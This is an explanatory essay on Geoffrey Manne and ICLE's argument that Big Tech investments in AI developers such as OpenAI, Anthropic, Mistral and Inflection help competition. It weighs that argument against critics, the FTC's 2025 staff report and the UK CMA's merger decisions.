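# Geoffrey Manne and ICLE on Big Tech Investments in AI Startups

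## Which deals are in dispute, and who are Manne and ICLE?

Geoffrey Manne is an antitrust scholar and the founder and president of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre in Portland, Oregon. Antitrust is the American name for competition law, the rules against monopolies, cartels and harmful mergers. ICLE is sceptical of applying those rules broadly. Since 2024, Manne and several colleagues have argued that large technology companies' investments in AI startups are more likely to help competition than harm it.

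The dispute centres on five deals. Four are partnerships in which a large technology firm gives an AI developer money, computing power or distribution without buying the company: Microsoft with OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT; Amazon and Google, separately, with Anthropic, which develops Claude; and Microsoft with the French startup Mistral AI. In the fifth, Microsoft hired much of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and licensed its technology, but Inflection remained a separate company. Competition authorities in the US, the UK and the EU have examined one or more of these deals, partly to find out whether they were effectively mergers.

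### Manne, ICLE and the cost of error

Manne studied law at the University of Chicago, worked as a research assistant to the judge Richard Posner, practised antitrust law and taught at Lewis & Clark Law School, according to ICLE's *Geoffrey A. Manne*. He also served briefly at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust authorities. In 2006 he left Lewis & Clark for a job in Microsoft's legal department, where he handled relations with law-and-economics academics, according to IE University's *Geoffrey A. Manne*. Microsoft is a party to three of the five deals, so readers weighing his argument may want to know of this connection, although it is old. Manne had founded ICLE a decade before Microsoft first invested in OpenAI.

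ICLE describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan. Its method is law and economics, which means judging a legal rule by its effects on prices, output, investment and innovation once firms adjust to it. Applying this method to antitrust quickly leads to the question of mistakes, because authorities have to judge a deal before they know how it will turn out. They can block a deal that would have done good (a false positive) or allow one that does harm (a false negative).

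Some simple algebra shows how the two mistakes trade off. Let *p* be the probability that a deal is harmful, *H* the damage if it is harmful and the authority allows it, and *B* the benefit that consumers lose if it is good and the authority blocks it. Blocking makes sense only when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

If the chance of harm is one in five, the harm has to be more than four times the benefit before blocking is the better choice. The formula doesn't inherently favour leniency, because with a large enough *H*, blocking is the better choice even for deals that are probably harmless. A sceptical view of antitrust requires a further claim about which mistake is worse.

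The classic version of that claim comes from Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago law professor and later a federal judge. He argued in 1984 that a court's mistake lasts longer when it condemns a useful practice than when it tolerates a monopoly. A monopoly's high profits attract new competitors who wear it down, but a precedent against a useful practice stands and deters every other firm from trying it.

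Manne, Auer and Zuniga (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, applied this reasoning to AI partnerships, telling the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that "the cost of false positives is particularly high in key industries like AI", because heavy enforcement could drive startups and investment out of the country. Two months later Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, told the US Justice Department that over-enforcement was currently a bigger threat than under-enforcement. The harm they have in mind comes from delaying deals as well as prohibiting them. Auer and Zúñiga (2024), in *AI Partnerships and Competition*, warned that holding up an investment by even a few months could do serious damage in such a fast-moving field.

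Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, was worried about the opposite mistake. Manne and his co-authors quote her as saying that "we don't want to repeat the mis-steps of the past with AI", meaning the years in which authorities did not act while the big online platforms consolidated their markets. She was saying that *H* had turned out to be large and lasting. The two camps could therefore agree on the inequality and still disagree about nearly every deal, because they put different numbers into it.

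### Why AI developers turn to cloud companies

Developers train a large AI model by running many specialised chips for weeks or months, and they need still more chips to serve the finished model to users. Mathews (2024) reported in *The FTC's inquiry into Microsoft, Amazon, and Alphabet's AI alliances* that training OpenAI's GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million. Most startups cannot raise that much. Mathews cites an estimate by the data firm PitchBook that six companies supplied about 44% of the capital going into generative AI. Groza gives a higher figure in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*, where big technology firms supplied two-thirds of the money that AI startups raised in 2023. By either estimate, a handful of companies provided much of the funding that usually comes from venture capital funds.

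Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud providers, which rent out computing power from their own data centres. They have the cash and they have the chips. They also get much of the money back, since a developer that takes their investment usually promises to spend heavily on their cloud. By November 2026 these promises had grown far larger than the investments themselves. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon up to April 2036 and about $121 billion to Google up to July 2033, and owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. That is about six times what Amazon has invested and nearly four times what Google has. (These are revenues, not profits; the cloud companies still have to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity.)

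Distribution is the other part of the exchange. Many businesses already buy their software through a cloud account, so a developer can reach them easily by selling its model there, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic earned 11% of its revenue this way in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. OpenAI has also become a large source of revenue for Microsoft. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found in Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought it $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of the company's total.

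### The five deals

The contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders know more about the sums invested than about the terms. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) noted that this makes the partnerships hard to analyse.

**Microsoft and OpenAI.** Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2023 it announced up to $10 billion more. It also built OpenAI's models into products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft has committed $13 billion in total and had paid $11.9 billion of it by 30 June 2026, according to 陆 (2026), *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

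Press reports in early 2024 put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 49%. It has been about 27% since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, when the stake was worth about $135 billion, according to 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026). At the same time, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The partnership has also become less exclusive. From January 2025 Microsoft had only a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity, and since April 2026 OpenAI has been free to offer its models and products on other companies' platforms.

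**Amazon and Anthropic.** In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. According to the law firm Wiggin's *AI partnerships Competition and Markets Authority invites comments*, Anthropic made Amazon its primary cloud provider for certain workloads and agreed to offer its models non-exclusively on Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models. By the time Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and held 14.6% of the company, worth about $161 billion at the offer price. Amazon also owns notes that it can exchange for more shares. Exchanging them all would raise its stake to 23.6%, but the notes carry a 12% ceiling, which Amazon chose not to waive for the flotation.

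In October 2023, Google agreed to invest $2 billion in Anthropic. By Anthropic's IPO, it had invested about $33 billion, including $10 billion of shares bought at the offer price, and held 13.4% of the company. Anthropic gets capital, access to Google's chips and a sales channel, while Google gets equity, a very large cloud customer and a fee on the Claude models it resells. Google's and Amazon's shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a special class of stock.

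**Microsoft and Mistral.** This deal is much smaller. In February 2024 Microsoft reportedly invested $16 million in Mistral, less than 1% of the company's $2.1 billion value. Mistral got to use Azure's supercomputers and offer its models on the Azure platform, and Microsoft got another developer's models to sell.

**Microsoft and Inflection.** In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders, including Mustafa Suleyman, and other staff. According to Manne and colleagues, it also paid $620 million for a non-exclusive right to sell access to Inflection's model. They told the CMA that all three deals it was looking at involved minority stakes (shareholdings of less than half), but the deal they describe here consists of a hiring and a licence, with no shareholding.

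The pairings of investors and startups are also less distinct than they were in 2024. Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, and Microsoft now holds shares in Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its IPO prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

### When a deal counts as a merger

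Merger control is the power to review an acquisition and block it or attach conditions. The test for whether an AI partnership falls under that power varies by jurisdiction, so the same contract could count as a merger in the UK but not in the EU.

The British test is the easier one to meet. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal that gives one company material influence over another, meaning the ability to affect its commercial policy. A small shareholding can be enough if other ties add to it. In its *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024), the CMA considered whether the partnership had created a "relevant merger situation" and, if so, whether it could be expected to lessen competition substantially in the UK. The case ended when the CMA found that the partnership had not created such a situation. According to the law firm Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent'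 partnerships*, the CMA also considered whether Mistral depended so heavily on its other agreements with Microsoft that Microsoft could steer its policy, and decided that it did not. A deal can also qualify without any shares changing hands. In Inflection's case, the CMA counted a team of staff, together with access to the company's intellectual property, as a business that Microsoft had acquired.

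The European Commission can step in only if a deal brings a lasting change of control. In EU law, control means decisive influence, which is roughly the power to determine a company's strategic decisions or to veto them. An investor with a minority stake, no board seat and no veto usually lacks that influence, however much computing power it supplies.

American law, by contrast, has no threshold of control. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits a company from acquiring any part of another's shares or assets if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition, so the FTC or the Justice Department could in principle challenge a minority stake. But they may not hear of it in advance. Buyers must notify them of large purchases of voting shares, but generally not of non-voting shares, the only kind that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic.

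In January 2024, the FTC began a study of the partnerships under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to hand over information. It sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Unlike a merger review, in which the authority clears a deal, attaches conditions or tries to stop it, a 6(b) study ends in a report. FTC staff explained when they published theirs in January 2025 that such studies have no specific law-enforcement purpose. The study's narrow scope also ruled out a full economic or legal analysis of the partnerships. The FTC can use what it learns to decide what to examine next, but it would have to bring a separate case to undo a deal.

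On 24 April 2024 Britain's CMA invited comments on the Mistral, Anthropic–Amazon and Inflection deals, with a deadline of 9 May, as SCL's *CMA seeks views on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024) reported. The CMA had not yet opened a formal review and was gathering information to decide whether to do so. ICLE filed its comments on the last day.

### The ICLE texts

Manne signed the three submissions to authorities but not the blog post.

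- 9 May 2024: Manne, Auer and Zuniga, submission to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority.
- 16 May 2024: Auer and Zúñiga, "Much Ado About Nothing?", a post on the blog Truth on the Market.
- 15 July 2024: Manne, Auer, Stout, Radic and Zuniga, submission to the US Justice Department.
- 21 November 2024: Manne, Auer, Stout, Radic and Zuniga, *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, submission to the Japan Fair Trade Commission.
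- Later: *AI Partnerships and Competition*, an ICLE white paper with the subtitle "Damned if You Buy, Damned if You Don't".

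## Why do Manne and ICLE say the investments help competition?

The fullest version of the argument is in the July 2024 submission to the US Justice Department. Manne and colleagues make five main claims there:

1. Large technology firms have far more data than AI startups do, but this gives them little advantage in AI.
2. They have bought minority stakes in the startups, and a minority stake does not bring control.
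3. Nobody has reported that the deals are exclusive.
4. The deals give startups money, computing power and customers faster than other investors could.
5. Blocking the deals would protect the company that is already ahead.

If claims 1 to 3 are right, the deals can do little harm. Claims 4 and 5 are about their benefits. In November 2024, Manne and colleagues sent much the same argument to the Japan Fair Trade Commission, adding passages on chips and skilled staff.

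### Does data give the big firms an advantage?

Several authorities feared a feedback loop in which a firm with many users collects more data, uses it to improve its product, and so attracts still more users. If that loop decided who wins, Google and Meta should have won the chatbot market. But the first big success came from OpenAI, which had no comparable store of data. In April 2023 ChatGPT reportedly had 206.7 million unique visitors, against 19.5 million for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The leading image generators that year also came from smaller firms, although Google and Meta had enormous collections of pictures.

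Manne and colleagues explain this by diminishing returns. Past a certain point, extra data improves a model very little, while better training methods and more careful selection of data can improve it a lot. A firm therefore needs enough data but doesn't need more than its rivals. The ChatGPT example is good evidence that data alone did not determine which firms succeeded in 2023. It is weaker evidence about later years, and Manne and colleagues concede that the incumbents' existing services could become an advantage once the industry focuses on making money and reaching scale.

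Microsoft's executives did not think their company's size had put it ahead either. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale". Nadella replied that this was why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. The exchange became public in the Google search trial, and a coalition of civil-society groups quoted it to the CMA in May 2024, in Article 19's *CMA's invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024). The coalition argued that Microsoft was buying what it had failed to build, so the email supports Manne's argument about data but also his critics' view of Microsoft's motive.

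The larger difficulty is that critics of the partnerships worry at least as much about computing power as about data, while the July submission spends about sixteen pages on data and five on the deals themselves. The Japanese submission partly addresses computing power. In it, Manne and colleagues argue that Nvidia's roughly 80% share of the AI chip market overstates its power, because Google, Amazon and others are designing their own chips. They add that a chip supplier that refused to serve AI developers would lose a lot of revenue, even if it made models itself.

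The same reasoning could apply to cloud companies, but it doesn't guarantee that they will treat every developer well. If a cloud company that sells its own models refuses to supply a developer, it loses that developer's fees but may gain some of the developer's users. Which effect is bigger depends on profit margins and on how many users would switch, and neither submission estimates these.

### Stakes without control

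The July submission assesses control partly by the size of each stake. Amazon had reportedly invested $4 billion in a company valued at $18.4 billion, which is about 22%. Microsoft's $16 million comes to about 0.8% of Mistral. Neither investor was reported to have board seats or special voting rights.

The Amazon figure is probably a little low, because dividing the whole sum by the later, higher valuation understates what the earlier money bought. Amazon's early investment was in notes that convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). But the stake was still well short of half, and events have supported Manne's view on formal control. Anthropic's founders were due to hold 50.1% of the votes after the flotation through a company of their own, according to EconoTimes'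 *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

Article 19 and its coalition partners made a different complaint, that an investor can have influence without control. They pointed to terms of the Amazon deal that were already public. Anthropic had made Amazon its primary cloud provider, had apparently agreed to train future models on Amazon's chips, and was giving Amazon's cloud customers early access to some features. The coalition argued that a company that has built its systems around one supplier may find it too expensive to leave, even if the contract allows it.

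This also matters legally, because the British test is material influence and the submission's arithmetic doesn't address it. Later filings show another way an investor can have leverage without votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

Auer and Zúñiga of ICLE call concerns about switching costs theoretical. Anthropic took large investments from two rival cloud companies, which makes it harder for either one to lock the startup in.

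### No reports of exclusivity

The claim about exclusivity, as Manne and colleagues state it, is the weakest of the five. They write that there were "no reports of exclusivity agreements" or of other commitments restricting access to the startups' models. But the contracts were confidential, so the absence of press reports is not much evidence of what they contained. The FTC had been using its legal powers since January to obtain information about three partnerships, including Amazon's with Anthropic.

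Manne and his co-authors make their claims about control and exclusivity only for Amazon and Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and Microsoft and Inflection, the same deals that the CMA had asked about. They do not make them for Microsoft and OpenAI, where a reported stake of 49% and an exclusive cloud contract would have made the case much harder. A footnote quotes two critics who say that the stake gave Microsoft "extraordinary influence", but Manne and his co-authors do not specifically answer them. The submission doesn't mention Google's investment in Anthropic.

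Mistral was known for releasing its models openly, but on the day it announced Microsoft's investment, it launched a closed one, Mistral Large. Article 19 and its partners took this as a sign that Microsoft was already steering the company. The timing is suggestive, but another possible explanation is that a startup has trouble charging for models it gives away. With a stake of less than 1%, Microsoft also could not have insisted on a closed model unless its computing power gave it leverage.

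Josef Drexl and Daria Kim, of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, make a more careful version of the objection. In a 2025 paper, summarised in their *AI Innovation Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2026), they do not treat a move away from open models as harmful in itself, because keeping control of a model can be a legitimate way to compete. They ask whether the developer was free to choose. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that competition generates knowledge. Nobody knows in advance which approach to AI will work best, so it is valuable for many firms to try their own. If a partner dictates by contract how a startup may license its models, there is one fewer independent attempt, even if the partner owns no shares.

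Drexl and Kim conclude that merger control is the wrong tool. The CMA let Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral go ahead because they did not meet the definition of a merger, which left open the question about the startups' freedom. Drexl and Kim would reform the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, and perhaps add a new competition-law instrument.

Manne could use Hayek's argument to reply that if nobody can know which approach will succeed, an authority can't know which contract terms would hinder it. All outside investors, including venture capital funds, attach conditions to their money, so much depends on how an authority would tell an undue restriction from a normal one. But Manne can't answer Drexl and Kim by pointing to the size of the stake, because their objection doesn't depend on ownership.

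### What the startups get

Manne and colleagues begin with the fact that the startups agreed to the deals. They infer that money from large technology firms must have some special advantage, or the startups would have raised it elsewhere. They recognize that this isn't conclusive, because an investor hoping for monopoly profits could also outbid everyone else, and the startup would be just as willing to accept. They set that possibility aside because they have already argued that the deals bring neither control nor exclusivity, so their case for the benefits depends on those two claims.

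Manne and ICLE list speed, infrastructure and distribution as the advantages of Big Tech investors. Amazon and Microsoft can quickly risk a few billion dollars because it is a small sum to them. They also already have working data centres and paying business customers.

The finance argument is weak, and Manne and his co-authors say that finance is outside their expertise. They cite a study as evidence that firms in competitive markets prefer selling shares to borrowing, but the sentence they quote is only about firms moving away from bank loans. They also acknowledge that AI startups were raising large sums from other sources. One of their examples is Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which raised $6 billion in May 2024.

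Distribution is a disputed benefit. Thibault Schrepel argues in *A Framework for Assessing the Competitiveness of AI Partnerships* (2025) that agreements that widen a firm's sales channels without meaningfully improving the product are more likely to harm competition. Manne and his co-authors themselves cite Schrepel's work to support their argument about data.

Their most interesting argument concerns what economists call hold-up. Suppose Anthropic spends $100 million adapting its software to Amazon's chips, and the work is useless on anyone else's. Before it starts, Anthropic can choose among suppliers. Once the money is spent, Amazon can raise its prices by a total of almost $100 million before it becomes worthwhile for Anthropic to leave and do the work again elsewhere. If Anthropic sees this coming, it may never adapt its software, even though both companies would have gained. (Amazon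 runs the same risk if it builds a data centre to suit a single customer.)

Owning part of a startup reduces an investor's incentive to extract money from it. If Amazon owns 22% of Anthropic and extracts an extra $50 million from it, its stake loses about $11 million in value, so Amazon gains $39 million instead of $50 million. An investor with a share *s* keeps 1 − *s* of whatever it extracts, so a 22% stake leaves most of the incentive in place.

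The theory that Manne and his co-authors cite for this point fits poorly with what they say about control. In a 1986 paper, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that ownership solves the problem because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. They wrote, "Ownership is the purchase of these residual rights of control." But Manne and his co-authors have just argued that Amazon acquired no control. If Amazon does have some of these rights, the deal raises more concern than they suggest. If it has none, Grossman and Hart's solution doesn't apply, and the stake helps only through the modest effect calculated above.

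### Who gains if authorities block the money?

Manne and colleagues write that a "leading firm like OpenAI might welcome" a decision to block a rival's funding. They thought serious competition for OpenAI might well have to come from the established platforms, either directly or through startups those platforms backed. This is a good argument in the case of Amazon and Anthropic, because Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI and needed a lot of money to catch up.

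This argument doesn't apply to the best-known deal, because OpenAI had become the leader with Microsoft's money. Blocking further investment by Microsoft in 2024 would have weakened the leader rather than protected it. Manne could reply that OpenAI was the challenger in 2019, when Google was ahead, and that backing it then was the kind of investment he defends. That seems right as history, but it doesn't give him a rule for when a partnership with a former challenger stops helping competition. Microsoft's deals with Mistral and Inflection raise a related problem, since OpenAI's biggest backer was also funding its rivals.

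The coalition also disputed the assumption that intervention slows innovation. Article 19 and its partners cited the 1956 US government settlement with the telephone monopoly AT&T, which opened more than 7,000 patents to competitors for free. A study they quote found that patenting in the affected fields rose by 25% relative to similar fields over the next five years, mostly because of small and new companies. This is a fair counterexample to any general claim that enforcement harms innovation. ICLE can answer that AT&T had been a monopoly for decades when the government acted, whereas in 2024 nobody had shown that any AI developer was one.

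### Barnett's defence of Microsoft and OpenAI

The submission leaves out a proper defence of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. The best source for one is *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026), by Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California whose earlier work Manne and his co-authors cite. Barnett describes a division of labour between OpenAI, which was good at research, and Microsoft, which had the capital and the data centres. Venture capital funds might not have risked such large sums on a company with no proven way of making money, and it was too early for OpenAI to go public. Barnett suggests that without Microsoft or a similar partner, OpenAI might still be a little-known startup.

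Barnett also challenges the theory behind the authorities' worries, that a firm can use its power in one market to take over an adjacent one. The classic objection is that a monopolist can collect its profit only once. Suppose that businesses will pay at most $100 for an AI service, and that competing developers can supply the model for $40. A company with a monopoly on cloud computing can already charge $60 for its part. Taking over the supply of the model wouldn't make businesses willing to pay more than $100, so if the company does so anyway, it probably expects to work more efficiently.

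Barnett accepts an exception when a dominant firm protects its original monopoly by shutting out a rival that is at least as efficient, denying it an input or a route to customers. His example is Microsoft's treatment of the web browser company Netscape in the 1990s. The coalition had something close to this in mind when it wrote that large firms were bringing AI startups "into their fold" so that the startups would never become a threat. So the disagreement is over whether Microsoft was able to shut anyone out.

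Barnett says it wasn't. Microsoft had no voting rights in OpenAI and gave up its observer's seat on the board in July 2024. OpenAI licensed its chatbot to Apple, and in 2025 it signed cloud deals with CoreWeave and Google. Microsoft spread its money across many AI companies, which looks more like hedging than a plan to dominate through one of them. (Barnett gives the number as about 96 in his text and 25 in one of his tables.) He warns that if authorities obstruct such deals, the large platforms may develop the models in-house, without independent developers.

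This account is strongest for the period after January 2025. Before then, as Barnett acknowledges, OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively. Groza, in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control*, thinks this early dependence raised justified concerns about whether OpenAI could go against Microsoft's interests. Groza also notes that the two companies' senior executives met regularly and their staff worked closely together.

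Some exclusivity also outlasted the period that Barnett covers. The April 2026 change to Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement allowed OpenAI's models to run on Amazon's Bedrock, according to Aivensa's *OpenAI and Microsoft amend partnership; exclusivity removed* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI was not free to sell everywhere before the change.

### How the forecast has fared

Anthropic is the best evidence for the 2024 forecast. When Manne and his co-authors presented it as a potential challenger in their submission, it was worth $18.4 billion. The offer price in November 2026 implies a value of about $1.1 trillion, going by Lichtenberg's figures for Amazon's stake, which is a sixtyfold increase in under three years. Anthropic also gets a much larger share of its revenue through the cloud companies' marketplaces than it did in 2023, so it did benefit from their distribution, but this also makes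 it dependent on them.

The evidence from consumer chatbots is less favourable. In December 2025 ChatGPT had about 75% of the American market, Microsoft's Copilot 9.4%, the startup Perplexity 7.4% and Google's Gemini almost 6%, according to figures Barnett cites from the web-traffic firm StatCounter. Copilot uses OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together had about 84%. Barnett treats the number of competitors as a healthy sign, but a critic could equally point to the 84%. Google's small share fits the claim that data isn't decisive. Barnett also says Google had recovered some ground after building Gemini into its search engine and office software, which suggests existing products can help an incumbent even when its data doesn't.

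New firms have continued to enter the market. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a chatbot that analysts estimate cost around $500 million in total. This is evidence against the fear that the market was closing, but it does little to show that the partnerships kept it open, because DeepSeek built partly on open models from Meta and Alibaba rather than on a deal with an American cloud company.

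Barnett's main example on prices is a June 2025 report that OpenAI was selling ChatGPT to businesses at a discount and taking customers from Microsoft. One example is weak evidence about prices in general, but it is evidence against the coalition's expectation that big investors would discourage startups from competing with them.

OpenAI's rivals are also less independent of one another than they appear. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it, and Microsoft owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A part-owner shares in a company's profits, so it has somewhat less reason to undercut that company. Shareholdings reduce hold-up for the same reason.

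The European policy centre cep says in *Competition in Generative AI* that companies' positions in this market can reverse several times during a single competition investigation. Manne would see that as a reason for authorities to hold back, but cep wants them to speed up, with monthly market assessments and fast-track reviews of major AI partnerships.

We can't tell from these outcomes whether the investments caused the competition, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Barnett argues that critics should show how a company like OpenAI could have entered as quickly by other means, and that otherwise they are comparing real markets with an imaginary ideal. That is reasonable to ask of anyone who wants to ban the deals, but Barnett's own claim that OpenAI might have stayed obscure without one is also a guess. xAI and DeepSeek entered without a comparable partnership,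 so not every entrant needed one. Anthropic's success may partly reflect Amazon's and Google's skill in picking a promising company that others would have funded anyway, perhaps more slowly. Without OpenAI to invest in, Microsoft might have tried harder to build leading models of its own, which would have added another competitor.

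## What did the US, UK and EU authorities find about the investments?

Manne and his colleagues had to rely on press reports about the contracts when they wrote their 2024 submissions. The FTC could demand the contracts and internal documents. On 17 January 2025, its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, using information the companies supplied up to September 2024.

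To protect trade secrets, the staff often wrote only that "at least one partnership" contained a particular term, so it is hard to tell which deal they meant. The UK authority named the companies in its decisions, which provide some of the missing details.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

The staff described Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic and Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits, which press reports said was capped at $92 billion. More than one partnership also gave the cloud company a cut of the developer's revenue. In internal documents, some of the companies discussed the possibility of the cloud company one day buying its partner outright, and some were less keen on the idea.

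At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff noted that the companies had used their rights to consult and advise to varying degrees. The investor Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until March 2023.

Microsoft's position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider was already public. The staff also found a less familiar restriction, a parity clause. Under at least one partnership, the developer couldn't launch a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or save a better version for its own customers. Such a clause lets the developer sell elsewhere but makes it harder to win customers away from the cloud company's marketplace.

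The FTC staff also wrote that "multiple partnerships" limited how far the developer could share the benefits of the deal with other cloud providers or companies. They studied three partnerships, two of them Anthropic's, so at least one of Anthropic's deals must have contained such a limit, though the staff did not identify which.

Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. It had also promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's, more than the $2.55 billion Google had invested by then. One cloud company listed the spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. One also noted that it was taking little risk, because if its partner ran out of money it could rent the same chips to someone else or use them itself. A venture capital fund has no such use for a failed startup's data centre, so this is better evidence for ICLE's view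 that cloud companies have a special advantage as investors than anything in ICLE's own finance argument.

The findings on information are the most awkward for ICLE, because none of the five claims in the July 2024 submission deals with the subject. All three cloud companies develop their own models, which may compete with their partners'. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI developers would need from data centres. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.

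Two of the internal documents also bear on whether the cloud companies would have built more themselves without the deals. In one, a company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, which suggests the deal helped create a future rival. In the other, executives of a cloud company agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI after investing in a developer. There, the partnership seems to have replaced a competitor, at least for a while.

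### The staff's predictions, and the objections to them

The staff also listed "areas to watch", which they presented only as possibilities. Cloud companies might keep scarce chips from developers other than their partners. Spending commitments and custom chips might make it too expensive for a developer to change clouds. The deals might concentrate skilled staff in a few firms, and a cloud company might use what it learned from a partner to compete with that partner.

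Two Republican FTC commissioners thought the staff should have left this part out. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, explained that he voted to publish the report because the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. But he argued that a quick study of five companies couldn't support predictions about the industry, and advised readers to skip the section or "read it with tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed, and suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between these companies contained terms restricting free speech.

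Ferguson is right that the predictions are only predictions, but readers who follow his advice will miss evidence from several internal documents that the staff included in that section. In 2023, for example, one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. This shows that there was a shortage, but not that the company was favouring its partner.

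Ferguson did not share ICLE's relaxed view of the deals either. He wrote that AI might be the biggest challenge yet to Big Tech's dominance, and that the FTC had to make sure incumbents did not blunt that threat by controlling AI innovators. Manne and his co-authors had called such fears misguided.

ICLE's chief economist, Brian Albrecht, criticised the inquiry, telling the news outlet GZero that it had "a flavor of 'we need to do something, and this is something.'" His remarks appear in ICLE's *Brian Albrecht on the FTC's AI Investigation*. He accepted that partnerships have no special immunity from antitrust law, but thought authorities should treat them more leniently than mergers. He wasn't commenting on the staff's findings, and Manne's three submissions also came before those findings.

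### Four British decisions

In their May 2024 submission to the CMA, Manne and colleagues argued that the partnerships probably didn't warrant a merger investigation, because the minority stakes had not given the investors control. They also argued that Britain could attract AI investment from the rest of Europe if it kept its rules predictable, and took as a sign of this French President Macron's complaint that the EU was going to regulate things it would no longer produce.

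The CMA closed all four of its cases on the investments without a full review, but for different reasons.

| Deal | Decision | Why the CMA closed the case | Did the investor have material influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No material influence | No |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | UK turnover and share of supply too small | Not decided |
| Google–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | No |
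| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No increase in control | Yes, since 2019 |

In each case the CMA found that it had no power to review the deal as a merger, so it did not rule on whether the deal harmed competition. In the OpenAI case, it wrote that its decision was not a finding that there were no competition concerns.

**Mistral.** Manne and his co-authors relied mainly on the size of Microsoft's investment, which they thought made significant influence over Mistral "all but impossible". Eight days after they filed, the CMA also concluded that Microsoft lacked such influence. Microsoft had paid €15 million for bonds that might later convert into less than 1% of the shares. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA also checked whether Mistral depended on Microsoft in other ways. It found that Mistral got most of its computing power elsewhere and sold its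 models through Amazon and others as well as Microsoft. If Mistral had depended on Azure, the small stake might not have been enough to rule out significant influence.

**Amazon and Anthropic.** In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA left the question of control open because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies together did not supply at least 25% of any relevant product or service. ICLE therefore can't count the decision as support for its view of control. Anthropic's UK turnover has almost certainly passed £70 million since then, given how fast the company has grown.

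The decision does support Manne and his co-authors on exclusivity. The CMA described Amazon's supply of computing power, its right to sell Anthropic's models and its licence to use them as non-exclusive. But Amazon also had a right to be consulted on significant business issues, and the CMA said this right could in principle contribute to material influence. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* in the same case, Anthropic had to tell Amazon first about any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. This is short of a veto, but it could put off other buyers, who would know that Amazon could try to outbid them.

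**Google and Anthropic.** The CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) ended after less than a month of formal review. The CMA looked at Google's consultation rights and its role as a source of money, computing power and customers, according to Verdict, and found no sign that these gave Google material influence over Anthropic. Manne and his co-authors made no claim about this deal, but the outcome fits their general view.

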